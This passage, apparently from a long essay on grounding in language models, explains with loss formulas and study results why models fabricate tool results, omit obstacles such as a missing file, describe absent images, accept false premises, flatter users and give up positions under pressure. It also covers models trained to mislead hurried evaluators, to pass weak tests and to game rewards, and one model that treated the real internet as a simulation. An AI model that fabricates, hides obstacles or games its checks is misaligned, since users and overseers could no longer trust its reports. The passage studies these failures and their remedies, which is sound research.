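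These rates therefore depend on that program as well as the models. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with the program, but in 93.5% when it used a built-in format for tool calls. If nothing interrupts a model after it writes a request for data, it can go on to write the data too.

Researchers also have to decide how to recognise an invented result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents in an environment where tools fail, and distinguishes agents that report missing data from agents that assert a specific result they never obtained. Two AI judges often disagreed when sorting the agents' behaviour into these categories, with agreement of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the correct ones. The second method is more consistent, but it could count an invented result as a success if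 it happened to be correct. Detecting such cases requires checking the agent's claims against the record of what its tools returned. In the study, adding a second model that made this kind of check and told the agent to correct its mistakes reduced fabrication.

### Leaving out a missing file

An agent can also mislead people by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

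Suppose an agent has to add up a company's annual sales from four quarterly files, but the third-quarter file is missing. If the agent makes up a figure for that quarter, it has invented a result. If it adds up the other three and presents the total as the annual figure, it has failed to report an obstacle. In the second case, every number it used came from a real file, and it may have responded to the error message by continuing without the missing one. Its work depended on its input, but it didn't report everything that input showed.

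The two failures need different checks. Comparing each claim in the report with the files would expose an invented figure for the third quarter, but it could miss the omission because the three figures the agent used would all be correct. To find the omission, someone would have to check whether the report mentions the error messages. An instruction to report obstacles can help prevent the omission because the agent already has the error message in its context, but no instruction can supply the missing sales figure.

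## Why the training objective allows a model to ignore its input

Developers don't intend to train models that describe photographs nobody attached, but in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that standard training allows it. A model can ignore its images and still do almost as well in training as one that uses them. The training data also has no examples with missing images, so the model is never penalized for answering without one.

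### The lowest loss a model can reach

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over all examples. The loss on each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0.152 bits when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, 1 bit at 50%, and 3.322 bits at 10%.

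Let $Q$ be a question, $V$ the image that comes with it and $A$ the correct answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and the first is correct in 90% of the training examples that ask it. A model that ignores the image has to give the same probabilities every time. If it gives the first answer 90%, its average loss is

$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

No other fixed probability does better. If the model gave the first answer 99%, it would lose less on the common cases but far more on the rare ones, and its average would rise to 0.677 bits. The general rule is that

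$$\text{average loss} = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $p$ stands for the true frequencies of the answers and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The entropy $H(p)$ is the uncertainty that remains however good the predictions are. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss is the entropy.

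For a model that uses only the question, that minimum is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q)$, the average uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. For a model that also uses the image, it is $H(A \mid Q, V)$. The best model that ignores images therefore trails the best model that uses them by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the image determines the answer, $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is zero and the gap in the example is the full 0.469 bits.

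| Probability of the likelier answer, given only the question | Gap in loss | Gap per token in a 200-token reply | Errors from always choosing the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.005 bits | 50% |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.002 bits | 10% |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 0.0004 bits | 1% |

The third column matters because developers usually average the loss over all the tokens in a reply. If the image affects only the verdict in a long reply, the gap almost disappears from the average. A developer who watched only the average could hardly tell a model that is always right from one that is wrong one time in ten.

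### Why the small gap does not settle what a model learns

The average also hides a strong incentive to use the image when predicting a few words. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) compared a model's loss on each word of an answer with the original image and with a blurred version. Blurring raised the loss on "black" by 6.08 nats and on "the" by 0.03 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training therefore gives a model a much stronger incentive to use the image when predicting a colour than when predicting an article. In the same study, models trained only on the examples and words that depended most on the image relied on images more and needed much less training data.

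Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model can reach a low loss while ignoring images, but they acknowledge that they have not proved that training will produce such a model. They suspect that it often does, because developers usually start with a language model that already predicts text well. The model can then reduce its loss by using the text before it has learned much from the images.

In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much images lowered the loss during training. Their models read pixels directly, without a separately trained component for processing images. At intervals, the researchers replaced each image with a plain grey one and recorded how much the loss rose. By the end of training, the reduction in loss from using the real image ranged from 3% for screenshots to 46% for charts.

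On scanned documents, the loss fell by 0.83 nats over most of the training, but replacing the document with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement came from predicting text better. Two other training runs reached almost identical losses, 1.433 and 1.432 nats, but used the images differently. When asked to locate something on a screen, one model got the leading digits of the coordinates right 44.6% of the time and the other 39.5%.

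### Swapping the image

Since the loss cannot reveal whether a model uses its images, Ahmed and colleagues define a separate measure, which they call grounding. It concerns only whether answers depend on the image, and not whether words refer to things. Write $P_V$ for the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers when a question comes with image $V$, and $P_{V'}$ for those it gives with $V'$, another image that could have come with the same question. Grounding is then

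$$G = \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}(P_V \,\|\, P_{V'})$$

over questions and pairs of images. Suppose the question is whether a street is wet. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for a photograph of a wet street and 10% for a dry one, the divergence is 2.54 bits. If it gives 90% both times, the divergence is zero.

This is a form of input dependence that also counts changes too small to alter the final answer, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that called every wet street dry and every dry street wet could score as highly as one that never made a mistake, so accuracy needs a separate check.

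Lee and Hwang's cat example combines the two. They kept a question and its answer, about a white cat beside its bowl, and changed only the picture. Compared with a blurred image, the matching photograph lowered the loss on that answer by 0.923 nats, a photograph of a cat that wasn't white lowered it by 0.409, and a photograph of a dog raised it by 0.520. The model assigned the answer a higher probability when the photograph matched it more closely.

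### Filling in a missing image

In an ordinary training set, every question comes with its matching image. Two models could make the same predictions on all these examples, and so have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other reports a fracture. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the model that declines. When the image is missing, a model must still assign probabilities to the next token, and it has to base them on what it learned from examples that had images.

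Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$P(\text{answer without an image}) = \sum_v w_v \, P(\text{same answer with image } v)$$

The weight $w_v$ is how likely the model takes image $v$ to be, given the question. Ahmed and colleagues then approximate this average by the model's answer for the single likeliest image. Suppose 70% of the scans that come with the question "Is there a tumour?" show one. Suppose also that the model says yes 95% of the time when it has a scan with a tumour, and 5% of the time when it has a scan without one. With no scan, it would say yes with a probability of

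$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

If the published scans lean towards serious disease, this would explain why the diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues collected did too. But replacing the average with the most likely image works only when one kind of image dominates. In the tumour example, the most likely image would give 95%, well above the average of 68%.

The formula also does not determine whether the model forms anything like a picture. If a model has learned accurately which images go with a question and which answers go with each image, the average over images equals $p(a \mid q)$, the prediction of a model that uses only the words. The two routes that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose, inventing an internal image and guessing from the wording, could therefore lead to the same probabilities, and ordinary training penalises neither.

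### Training a model to decline

The obvious remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues gave the model each of 3,000 questions with four different images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, such as a different chest X-ray, and a wrong one of another kind. With the correct image, the target was the correct answer. With the other three, the target was a statement that the image was blank or did not show what the question was about.

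They trained ten models this way, some more than once from different random starting points, and tested the 15 resulting models on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45.0 to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images, and afterwards on 2.9 to 18.1%. The true rates are probably lower, because in a sample the automated judge counted more answers as mirages than people did. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, one model's rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

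Ahmed and colleagues also retrained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different parts of the data.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | Mirages, wrong image of another kind | Refusals with the correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
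| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row fits the theory well, since more training on valid examples made the model answer almost everything. Part of that rise may come from the short answers in the training data, which leave no room to mention a problem. Asking the untrained model for a direct answer also raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The fourth row indicates that practice at refusing isn't enough, because the model also has to learn that the image determines whether to refuse.

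The training also made models refuse to answer some questions when the image was fine. Across four training runs of the same Qwen model, these false refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25.0% and were most common in the runs with the fewest mirages. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less probable. In one Qwen run, this reduced false refusals from 29.2 to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0 to 10.3%.

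### The contrast in the theorem

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a change to the loss can exclude models that ignore images. They add a term that compares the correct image $v_0$ with several incorrect ones for the same question:

$$-\log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_{k} p_\theta(a \mid q, v_k)}$$

The term is small when the correct answer is more probable with the correct image than with the others. A model that ignores images gives the answer the same probability whichever image it is given. With five candidate images, its loss on this term is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, the same as guessing at random which image is correct. If the images carry any information about the answers, a model that uses them can do better, so a model that ignores them cannot minimise the combined loss.

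In a preliminary study, training a model on this contrast lowered its mirage rate only from 75.9% to 71.8%, while training on examples with refusals lowered it to 9.7%. The contrast did make the model better at identifying which image supported an answer, at least on a small set of training questions. But the formula compares images only with one another, so the model doesn't learn what to say when there is no image and can still invent a substitute.

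In the main experiments, the first stage of training taught the model to match questions with images, but it used a contrast the theorem does not cover. That stage raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when used without the later training on refusals and without a filter to reject unsuitable images.

### Documents and tool results

Ahmed and colleagues write only about images, but their derivation doesn't require $V$ to be an image, so it also applies to any other evidence in a model's context, including documents and tool results. In the earlier example of October rain in Oslo, the weather service's report provides about 0.69 bits of information to a model that has only the question. A document stating that Oslo is the capital of Norway provides no information to a model that has already stored that fact.

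A training set full of such facts would therefore do little to teach a model to use the documents that accompany them. Goyal and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), found that fine-tuning on examples of this kind makes models rely more on stored knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* addresses this by training models on documents that contradict their stored knowledge, so that they can reach the target answer only by using the document. Like the models in MemToC that repeated whatever their tools returned, a model trained this way might also accept false information from documents.

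As with missing input, a model can't learn from its training data how to respond to a failed tool call if every call in that data succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company disabled tools or made them return errors during training, removed images and other content from requests, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. With a broken browsing tool, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. With missing charts, the rates were 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 87% for o3.

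The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. It also did not carry over to every case, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 still answered some questions about missing images in other tests. Other parts of training can counteract it, for example by rewarding lucky guesses.

### Where the evidence is informative

The training objective penalizes a model only slightly for ignoring an image when the question nearly determines the answer, but much more when it doesn't. Before their main experiments, Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions with and without images. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On a set of difficult medical questions, it was 41% without the image and 43% with it.

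The models also tended to ask for the image when it would have helped. Without it, they declined to answer 43% of the document questions but only 3% of the medical ones. The format of the questions may explain much of this difference, because the medical questions were multiple-choice and most of the document questions were not. Among multiple-choice questions alone, the models were hardly more likely to decline when the image would have helped.

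Models that receive documents as text generally use them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied document 94 to 100% of the time. Pretraining is a likely reason, since the next word in ordinary text often depends on details given earlier, such as a character's name.

The same objective can teach a model to read an image, but this takes more training. To measure how much models relied on reading, Ge and colleagues shuffled the patches of each document image, which scrambles the text but keeps the colours and textures. Shuffling raised the loss of their small models by only 0.04 to 0.07 nats. It raised the loss of larger public models that also take pixels directly as input, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, by 0.53 to 0.76 nats. When one of the small models was given a pretrained component for processing images, showing it the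 document raised its accuracy on digits in the answers from 62% to 90%. Without that component, the document added only two or three percentage points.

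## How rewards for prompt-fit, coherence and accuracy affect grounding

Pretraining teaches a model to use its context where this helps it predict the next word, and penalises it very little for ignoring an image or document that barely improves the prediction. Post-training changes these incentives because developers score whole answers. A score can reflect how well an answer suits the prompt, whether its parts are consistent, whether a rater thinks it is true, or whether it worked when tested. Good answers usually have all four qualities, so developers can easily reward one while hoping to get another.

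### One answer scored four ways

Suppose Oslo has been dry all day, but someone travelling there misreads the weather report and tells a model that it has been raining all day. The traveller asks whether the pitch will be too wet for tonight's match. The model replies that a full day of rain will have left the grass waterlogged, that a waterlogged pitch is unsafe, and that the organisers will probably call off the match.

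| What training rewards | Where the score comes from | How this answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-fit | The user's rating | Well, because it answers the question and accepts its premise |
| Coherence | A search for contradictions | Well, because each sentence supports the next |
| Judged accuracy | A rater's opinion of whether it is true | Well, if the rater knows about wet grass but doesn't look up the weather |
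| Checked outcome | What happens at the pitch | Badly, because the match goes ahead |

Only the last score has to depend on the weather in Oslo. The third would depend on it if the rater checked, but raters often have little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human preferences.) A single preference score can therefore mix the first three qualities.

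### Accepting what the user assumes

An answer can fit a prompt just by accepting the prompt's assumptions. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them in ways that make its answers less accurate.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false premises, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for explaining the photoelectric effect). When a request contained little besides the premise, the models corrected 80 to 99% of them. The researchers then put the same premises into ordinary tasks, such as a student's request for 50 words for a thesis, without any extra explanation. GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of the premises it had corrected before, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant model, accepted 19%.

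Those figures count a premise as accepted if the model accepted it in any of up to ten versions of the task, so they overstate how often a user who asks once would see a premise accepted. A separate test measured acceptance under each type of wording. With the full task wording, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 60% of the premises without hedging, compared with 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the task wording, no model accepted more than 5%.

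A word limit alone raised acceptance by about 9 percentage points on average, but lack of space does not seem to be the reason, since Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more premises with a 3,000-word limit than with a 50-word limit. Wording that discouraged checking had a much larger effect. Gemini's acceptance rate was 84% with phrases such as "no need to verify the basics", compared with 29% with a milder instruction.

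Chen and colleagues also examined the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The false words were about as surprising to the model inside a task as outside one, and the researchers concluded that it detected the error but did not act on it. Surprise is weak evidence for this, because an unfamiliar truth can also be surprising. An intervention provided stronger evidence. The researchers calculated how the model's activations differed between when it corrected a premise and when it complied, then added that difference while it was answering. The model corrected 58% of the premises it had previously left uncorrected.

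Some of this acceptance may be reasonable. The same small model was most likely to accept premises about nonexistent versions of AI systems, and least likely to accept premises that credited an achievement to the wrong person. A model's weights contain no information about versions released after its training ended, so it may have to rely on what the user says about them.

### Evidence and insistence

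A user's remark can be good evidence, as in case (b), where the user had looked out of the window. A model should change its answer when a user gives a reason, but not when the user only repeats a claim more firmly.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) test models on this distinction. A simulated user sends five messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply. The model fails one rule if it abandons a well-supported position under pressure alone, and another if it refuses to revise its position after the user provides new evidence. They found that eight widely used models either drifted towards agreement over the conversation or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. They chose the 500 scenarios partly because another model had failed them, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

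Some models change their answers without being given a reason. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used questions that three small models had answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the order of the options. Pushback with no content changed 38.6% of these answers for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B, so the tendency varies greatly between models of similar size. Llama changed slightly fewer answers, 32.8%, when the user stated a wrong opinion.

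A bad argument can mislead a model more than a bare opinion can. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to an exercise. A complete worked justification, taken from another model's mistaken attempt, was by far the most disruptive. Yielding to an argument is more forgivable than yielding to an opinion, since arguments should influence answers, but the models could have found the error by working through it.

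Giving models time to reason helps only a little. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims, with requests that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. When the request demanded a supporting article, they failed to challenge 37 to 70%. Some of those failures are ambiguous, because a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions without endorsing the claim, and a reader who receives only the article can't tell the difference.

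### What training for satisfaction does to evidence

Models might learn from ordinary text to accept a question's premises, since replies there usually build on them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after preference training to isolate its effect. The paper takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to whether they are true, unlike lies, which require the speaker to keep track of the truth to hide it.

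In their main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant. It had a list of product features, while the customer could see only the prices and asked for a product with a particular feature. The researchers varied the cheapest product's entry so that the feature was present, absent or not listed. This table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

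| Entry in the model's table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, changing the table entry from "absent" to "present" made the model 76 points more likely to say that the product had the feature. After training, the same change made it only 30 points more likely. The model had learned to rely less on the table because a pleasing answer earned a high score whatever the table showed.

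Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief $p$. They recorded what it told the customer as $y$, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An honest model has a correlation near 1 and a systematic liar has one near −1, so both score close to zero. A model whose claims vary independently of its beliefs scores close to 1. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

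Whether $p$ measures belief is debatable. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that nobody has a reliable way to infer a degree of belief in what a sentence means from a token's probability. The index does at least show that the same model's answers depended less on one another after training.

Training also made the model more likely to mislead customers with true statements, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated harm of these statements to the customer's decision rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. A reward based on the factual accuracy of each separate sentence would not penalize such statements.

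Liang and colleagues used small models and rewarded them for immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers usually try to reward accuracy and honesty too. The experiment shows what happens when prompt-fit dominates the reward, but current chatbots may not have been trained that way.

### The isolation objection to coherence

A model can be coherent without being accurate, so rewarding coherence may not be a good remedy for sycophancy, even though a model that agrees with everyone will soon contradict itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), whom Millière and Buckner discuss, list coherence and accuracy as separate conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief.

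According to coherence theories of knowledge, a belief is justified if it fits with a person's other beliefs. The isolation objection to these theories is that a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still have no contact with the world. In the 1930s, the philosopher Moritz Schlick raised a related objection to coherence as a test of truth. He thought it would make a consistent fairy tale as true as a history book.

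Laurence BonJour replied in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that a justified system of beliefs has to receive input. Someone who looks at a wet street believes it is wet without choosing to or working it out. BonJour required a system to treat many such spontaneous beliefs as likely to be true, so that they can overturn earlier beliefs. If the system stays coherent for a long time while accommodating them, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world. A fairy tale doesn't have to accommodate such beliefs. However, a person could be wrong about which of their beliefs come from observation, and checking this would require more beliefs. BonJour later gave up the coherence theory.

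Donald Davidson, in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), denied that a set of beliefs could be as isolated as the objection supposes. He argued that, in simple cases, what a belief is about depends on what usually causes it. To interpret a stranger's language, we have to match the sentences the stranger accepts with the circumstances that prompt them, such as rain, so we could not find the stranger wrong about nearly everything. Davidson concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, which gives us a reason to trust a belief that fits with the rest. Critics reply that this makes truth too easy. If a computer had always fed signals to a brain in a vat, the brain's beliefs might be mostly true, but about the computer.

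Suppose developers reward a model only for giving compatible answers about Oslo. Whatever the actual weather, the model would earn the full reward for answering that it is raining, the streets are wet and visitors need umbrellas, or that it is dry, the streets are dry and nobody needs an umbrella.

A weather tool can provide the kind of input BonJour required, since the model does not choose what the tool returns. But a reward for consistency could teach the model to reject a result that conflicts with what it has written. Mythos 5 kept its account of events consistent by treating the real internet as part of a simulation.

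Davidson's argument is less help here. If the word "rain" in a model is about rain because rain caused people to write about it, many of the model's general claims about rain may well be true, but the model could still easily be wrong about whether it rained this afternoon.

### When agreement is evidence

Consistency can still be evidence of truth. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and several witnesses are each right with probability $r$, independently of one another. If $n$ of them give the same answer, the odds that it is true are

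$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^n$$

If each witness is right 60% of the time and five agree, their answer is about 88% likely to be true. If four of them copied the first, the answer is still only 60% likely to be true. If each is right half the time, the answer is 50% likely to be true however many agree, because the witnesses have no evidence for their agreement to strengthen.

Developers sometimes ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This can remove random slips, such as an error in arithmetic. But all the answers come from the same weights, so on a question of fact, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If the model learned something false, it may repeat it every time.

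The steps of a single answer can also be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which two models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In most of those cases, it made small errors while gathering support for the claim, then built on those errors to reach a confident, coherent conclusion.

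### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Rewarding true answers seems the obvious solution, but much depends on how the score treats a model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

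$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Answering "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is above zero. This holds even for a guess at a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is about 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

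They propose subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a developer can set $c/(1+c)$ equal to $t$, which gives a penalty of

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the threshold, so that a model can answer only when its confidence is high enough.

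The penalty matters a great deal when a tool fails. In the earlier October example, rain falls in Oslo on 40% of afternoons, so a model with an empty tool result has a 60% chance of being right if it says that it is dry. With ordinary scoring, that guess is worth 0.6 points and "I don't know" is worth nothing. With a 3-point penalty, the guess is worth

$$0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

and the model does better to say that it doesn't know. If a working tool reports rain and raises the probability to 93%, answering is worth about 0.7 points. The penalty therefore rewards a model for noticing whether the result arrived. Ordinary scoring rewards it for answering either way, and Kalai and colleagues point out that adding a search tool does not change this when the search finds nothing conclusive.

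*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Training rewards are separate from benchmarks, so developers can still reward a model for admitting ignorance, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 with broken tools. But developers also compete on benchmark scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which predict human ratings during training, also favour confident answers.

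A penalty for wrong answers only works if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were 95% sure will keep answering and losing points. More training with the penalty might correct this, though only on questions like those in the training data.

### What training for accuracy selects

A well-designed accuracy score might do more than reduce errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, which is the second of their two conditions for reference. Their argument has three steps:

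1. Training keeps internal states that help produce high-scoring answers and changes those that don't.
2. When raters prefer accurate answers, the score depends on how the world is.
3. So some of the surviving states are there because they carry information about the world, and carrying it is their function.

Their example is direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, where judges preferred the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. The model's immediate function is still to predict the next token, but doing so now serves the further function of describing the world correctly.

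Jumbly Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a relatively small part of training. Pretrained models are already impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning were what gave them meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning. Many simple organisms have internal states that represent something, and a complex system could produce impressive output without such states.

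Their account also implies, like Mandelkern and Linzen's, that two identical models could differ in what they refer to. If a model that was only pretrained ended up, by coincidence, with the same weights as a fine-tuned one, some of its states would not refer to the world, although the same states in the fine-tuned model would. They accept this result, but someone who thinks meaning depends on what a system can do now will take it as a reason to reject the account.

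A more practical objection is that raters may reward answers for looking true. Wen and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They gave evaluators the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. After preference training with a general reward model, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

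This weakens the second step of the argument. If a reward followed those evaluators' judgments, a false answer of this kind would be rewarded 70% of the time, so even an answer that always won approval would be rewarded only 30 percentage points more often. It also supports Cojocariu's contrast with frogs, since a frog gets no food from striking at a shadow, but a model gets the full reward for a false answer that convinces its rater.

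Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that truth still has some advantage. They claim only that training gives states this function in areas where it emphasised accuracy. That seems right for facts that raters can easily check. For example, if raters compare a model's answer about the weather with the tool result in its context, training favours states that carry the result into the answer. When facts are hard to check, the same training may favour states that track what a hurried rater will accept.

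### Programs and proofs

Developers can avoid raters' mistakes by rewarding results that a machine can check. In programming, the model writes many solutions to a problem, and developers run each one on a set of tests and train the model to make the successful ones more probable. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The model gets no reward for a persuasive explanation if the program crashes or a step in the proof is invalid.

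However, rewarding accuracy works only as well as the check used to measure it. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest of about 34 tests for each problem. They chose this weak check because people evaluating programs tend to write only a few simple tests. Training raised evaluators' approval by 14.3 points but barely improved the programs. After training, some programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed others, and the code was harder to read. A fuller set of tests would catch more of these failures but could still miss some.

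A machine can also check exactly what it was told to check, even if the developers wanted something else. Wen and colleagues mention a well-known case from 2016 in which a model controlling a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, because hitting them earned points.

Proof checkers come closest to closing this gap. If the rules are sound and the checker works, a false theorem can't pass. But someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A proof checker also tests only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which is a strict kind of coherence. This is enough for much of mathematics, but it can't establish facts about the world, such as whether it is raining.

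### Whether checked training improves factual answers

Many recent reasoning models learned partly from problems with checkable answers, so they offer some evidence of whether this training makes models more reliable about other facts. The training helps with questions a model can work out from the prompt. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted correctly by spelling out the word.

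The evidence is mixed for facts that a model has to recall. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning models were slightly more accurate overall but also took a definite position more often. On claims that were partly true and partly false, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5.0% when it reasoned. They also cite research in which reasoning models invented more facts and declined to answer unanswerable questions less often. This would follow from Kalai and colleagues' argument if the training gave no credit for declining.

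These results do not isolate the effect of the training. In several comparisons, Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so both versions had the same training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 did differ in training, but R1 also wrote out its steps. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model with checked problems and another without them, then test both on unrelated facts.

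Rewarding the final answer also does little to directly shape the steps before it. Millière and Buckner describe research in which models trained on invalid or even nonsensical reasoning steps sometimes gave more correct answers than models trained on valid ones. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that all the steps before it are true.

### Robots that have to succeed

Training a model to control a robot extends the check to the physical world. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces movements. Google built RT-2 by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further to control a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence, whose training data includes the position of the robot's own body.

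If a model controlling a robot misjudges where a cup is, the gripper misses it. An internal state that tracks the cup's position helps the robot succeed, so training can reinforce that state without relying on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can add to any reference the model already had from its training on language.

Robot training often rewards success only indirectly. In much of it, a model learns by imitation, predicting the movements a person made while operating the robot. The reward depends on matching the recorded movements, and success matters only because developers mostly kept recordings of successful attempts. Learning from text is similar, since other people's dealings with the world also shape that data. The connection to success is more direct when a robot tries the task itself and learns from whether the cup reached the shelf.

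Even then, the connection covers only what the robot has to deal with. Rewarding it for picking up cups can select for states that track cups, shelves and the robot's gripper, but doesn't ground the same model's claims about uranium or about the weather in a city where it has no camera.

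## What a reader can infer from a model's output

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is raining in Oslo has to decide whether to believe the answer without being able to probe the model's activations or examine its training. Many apps also don't show exactly what a tool returned.

### Testimony, instrument reading or guess

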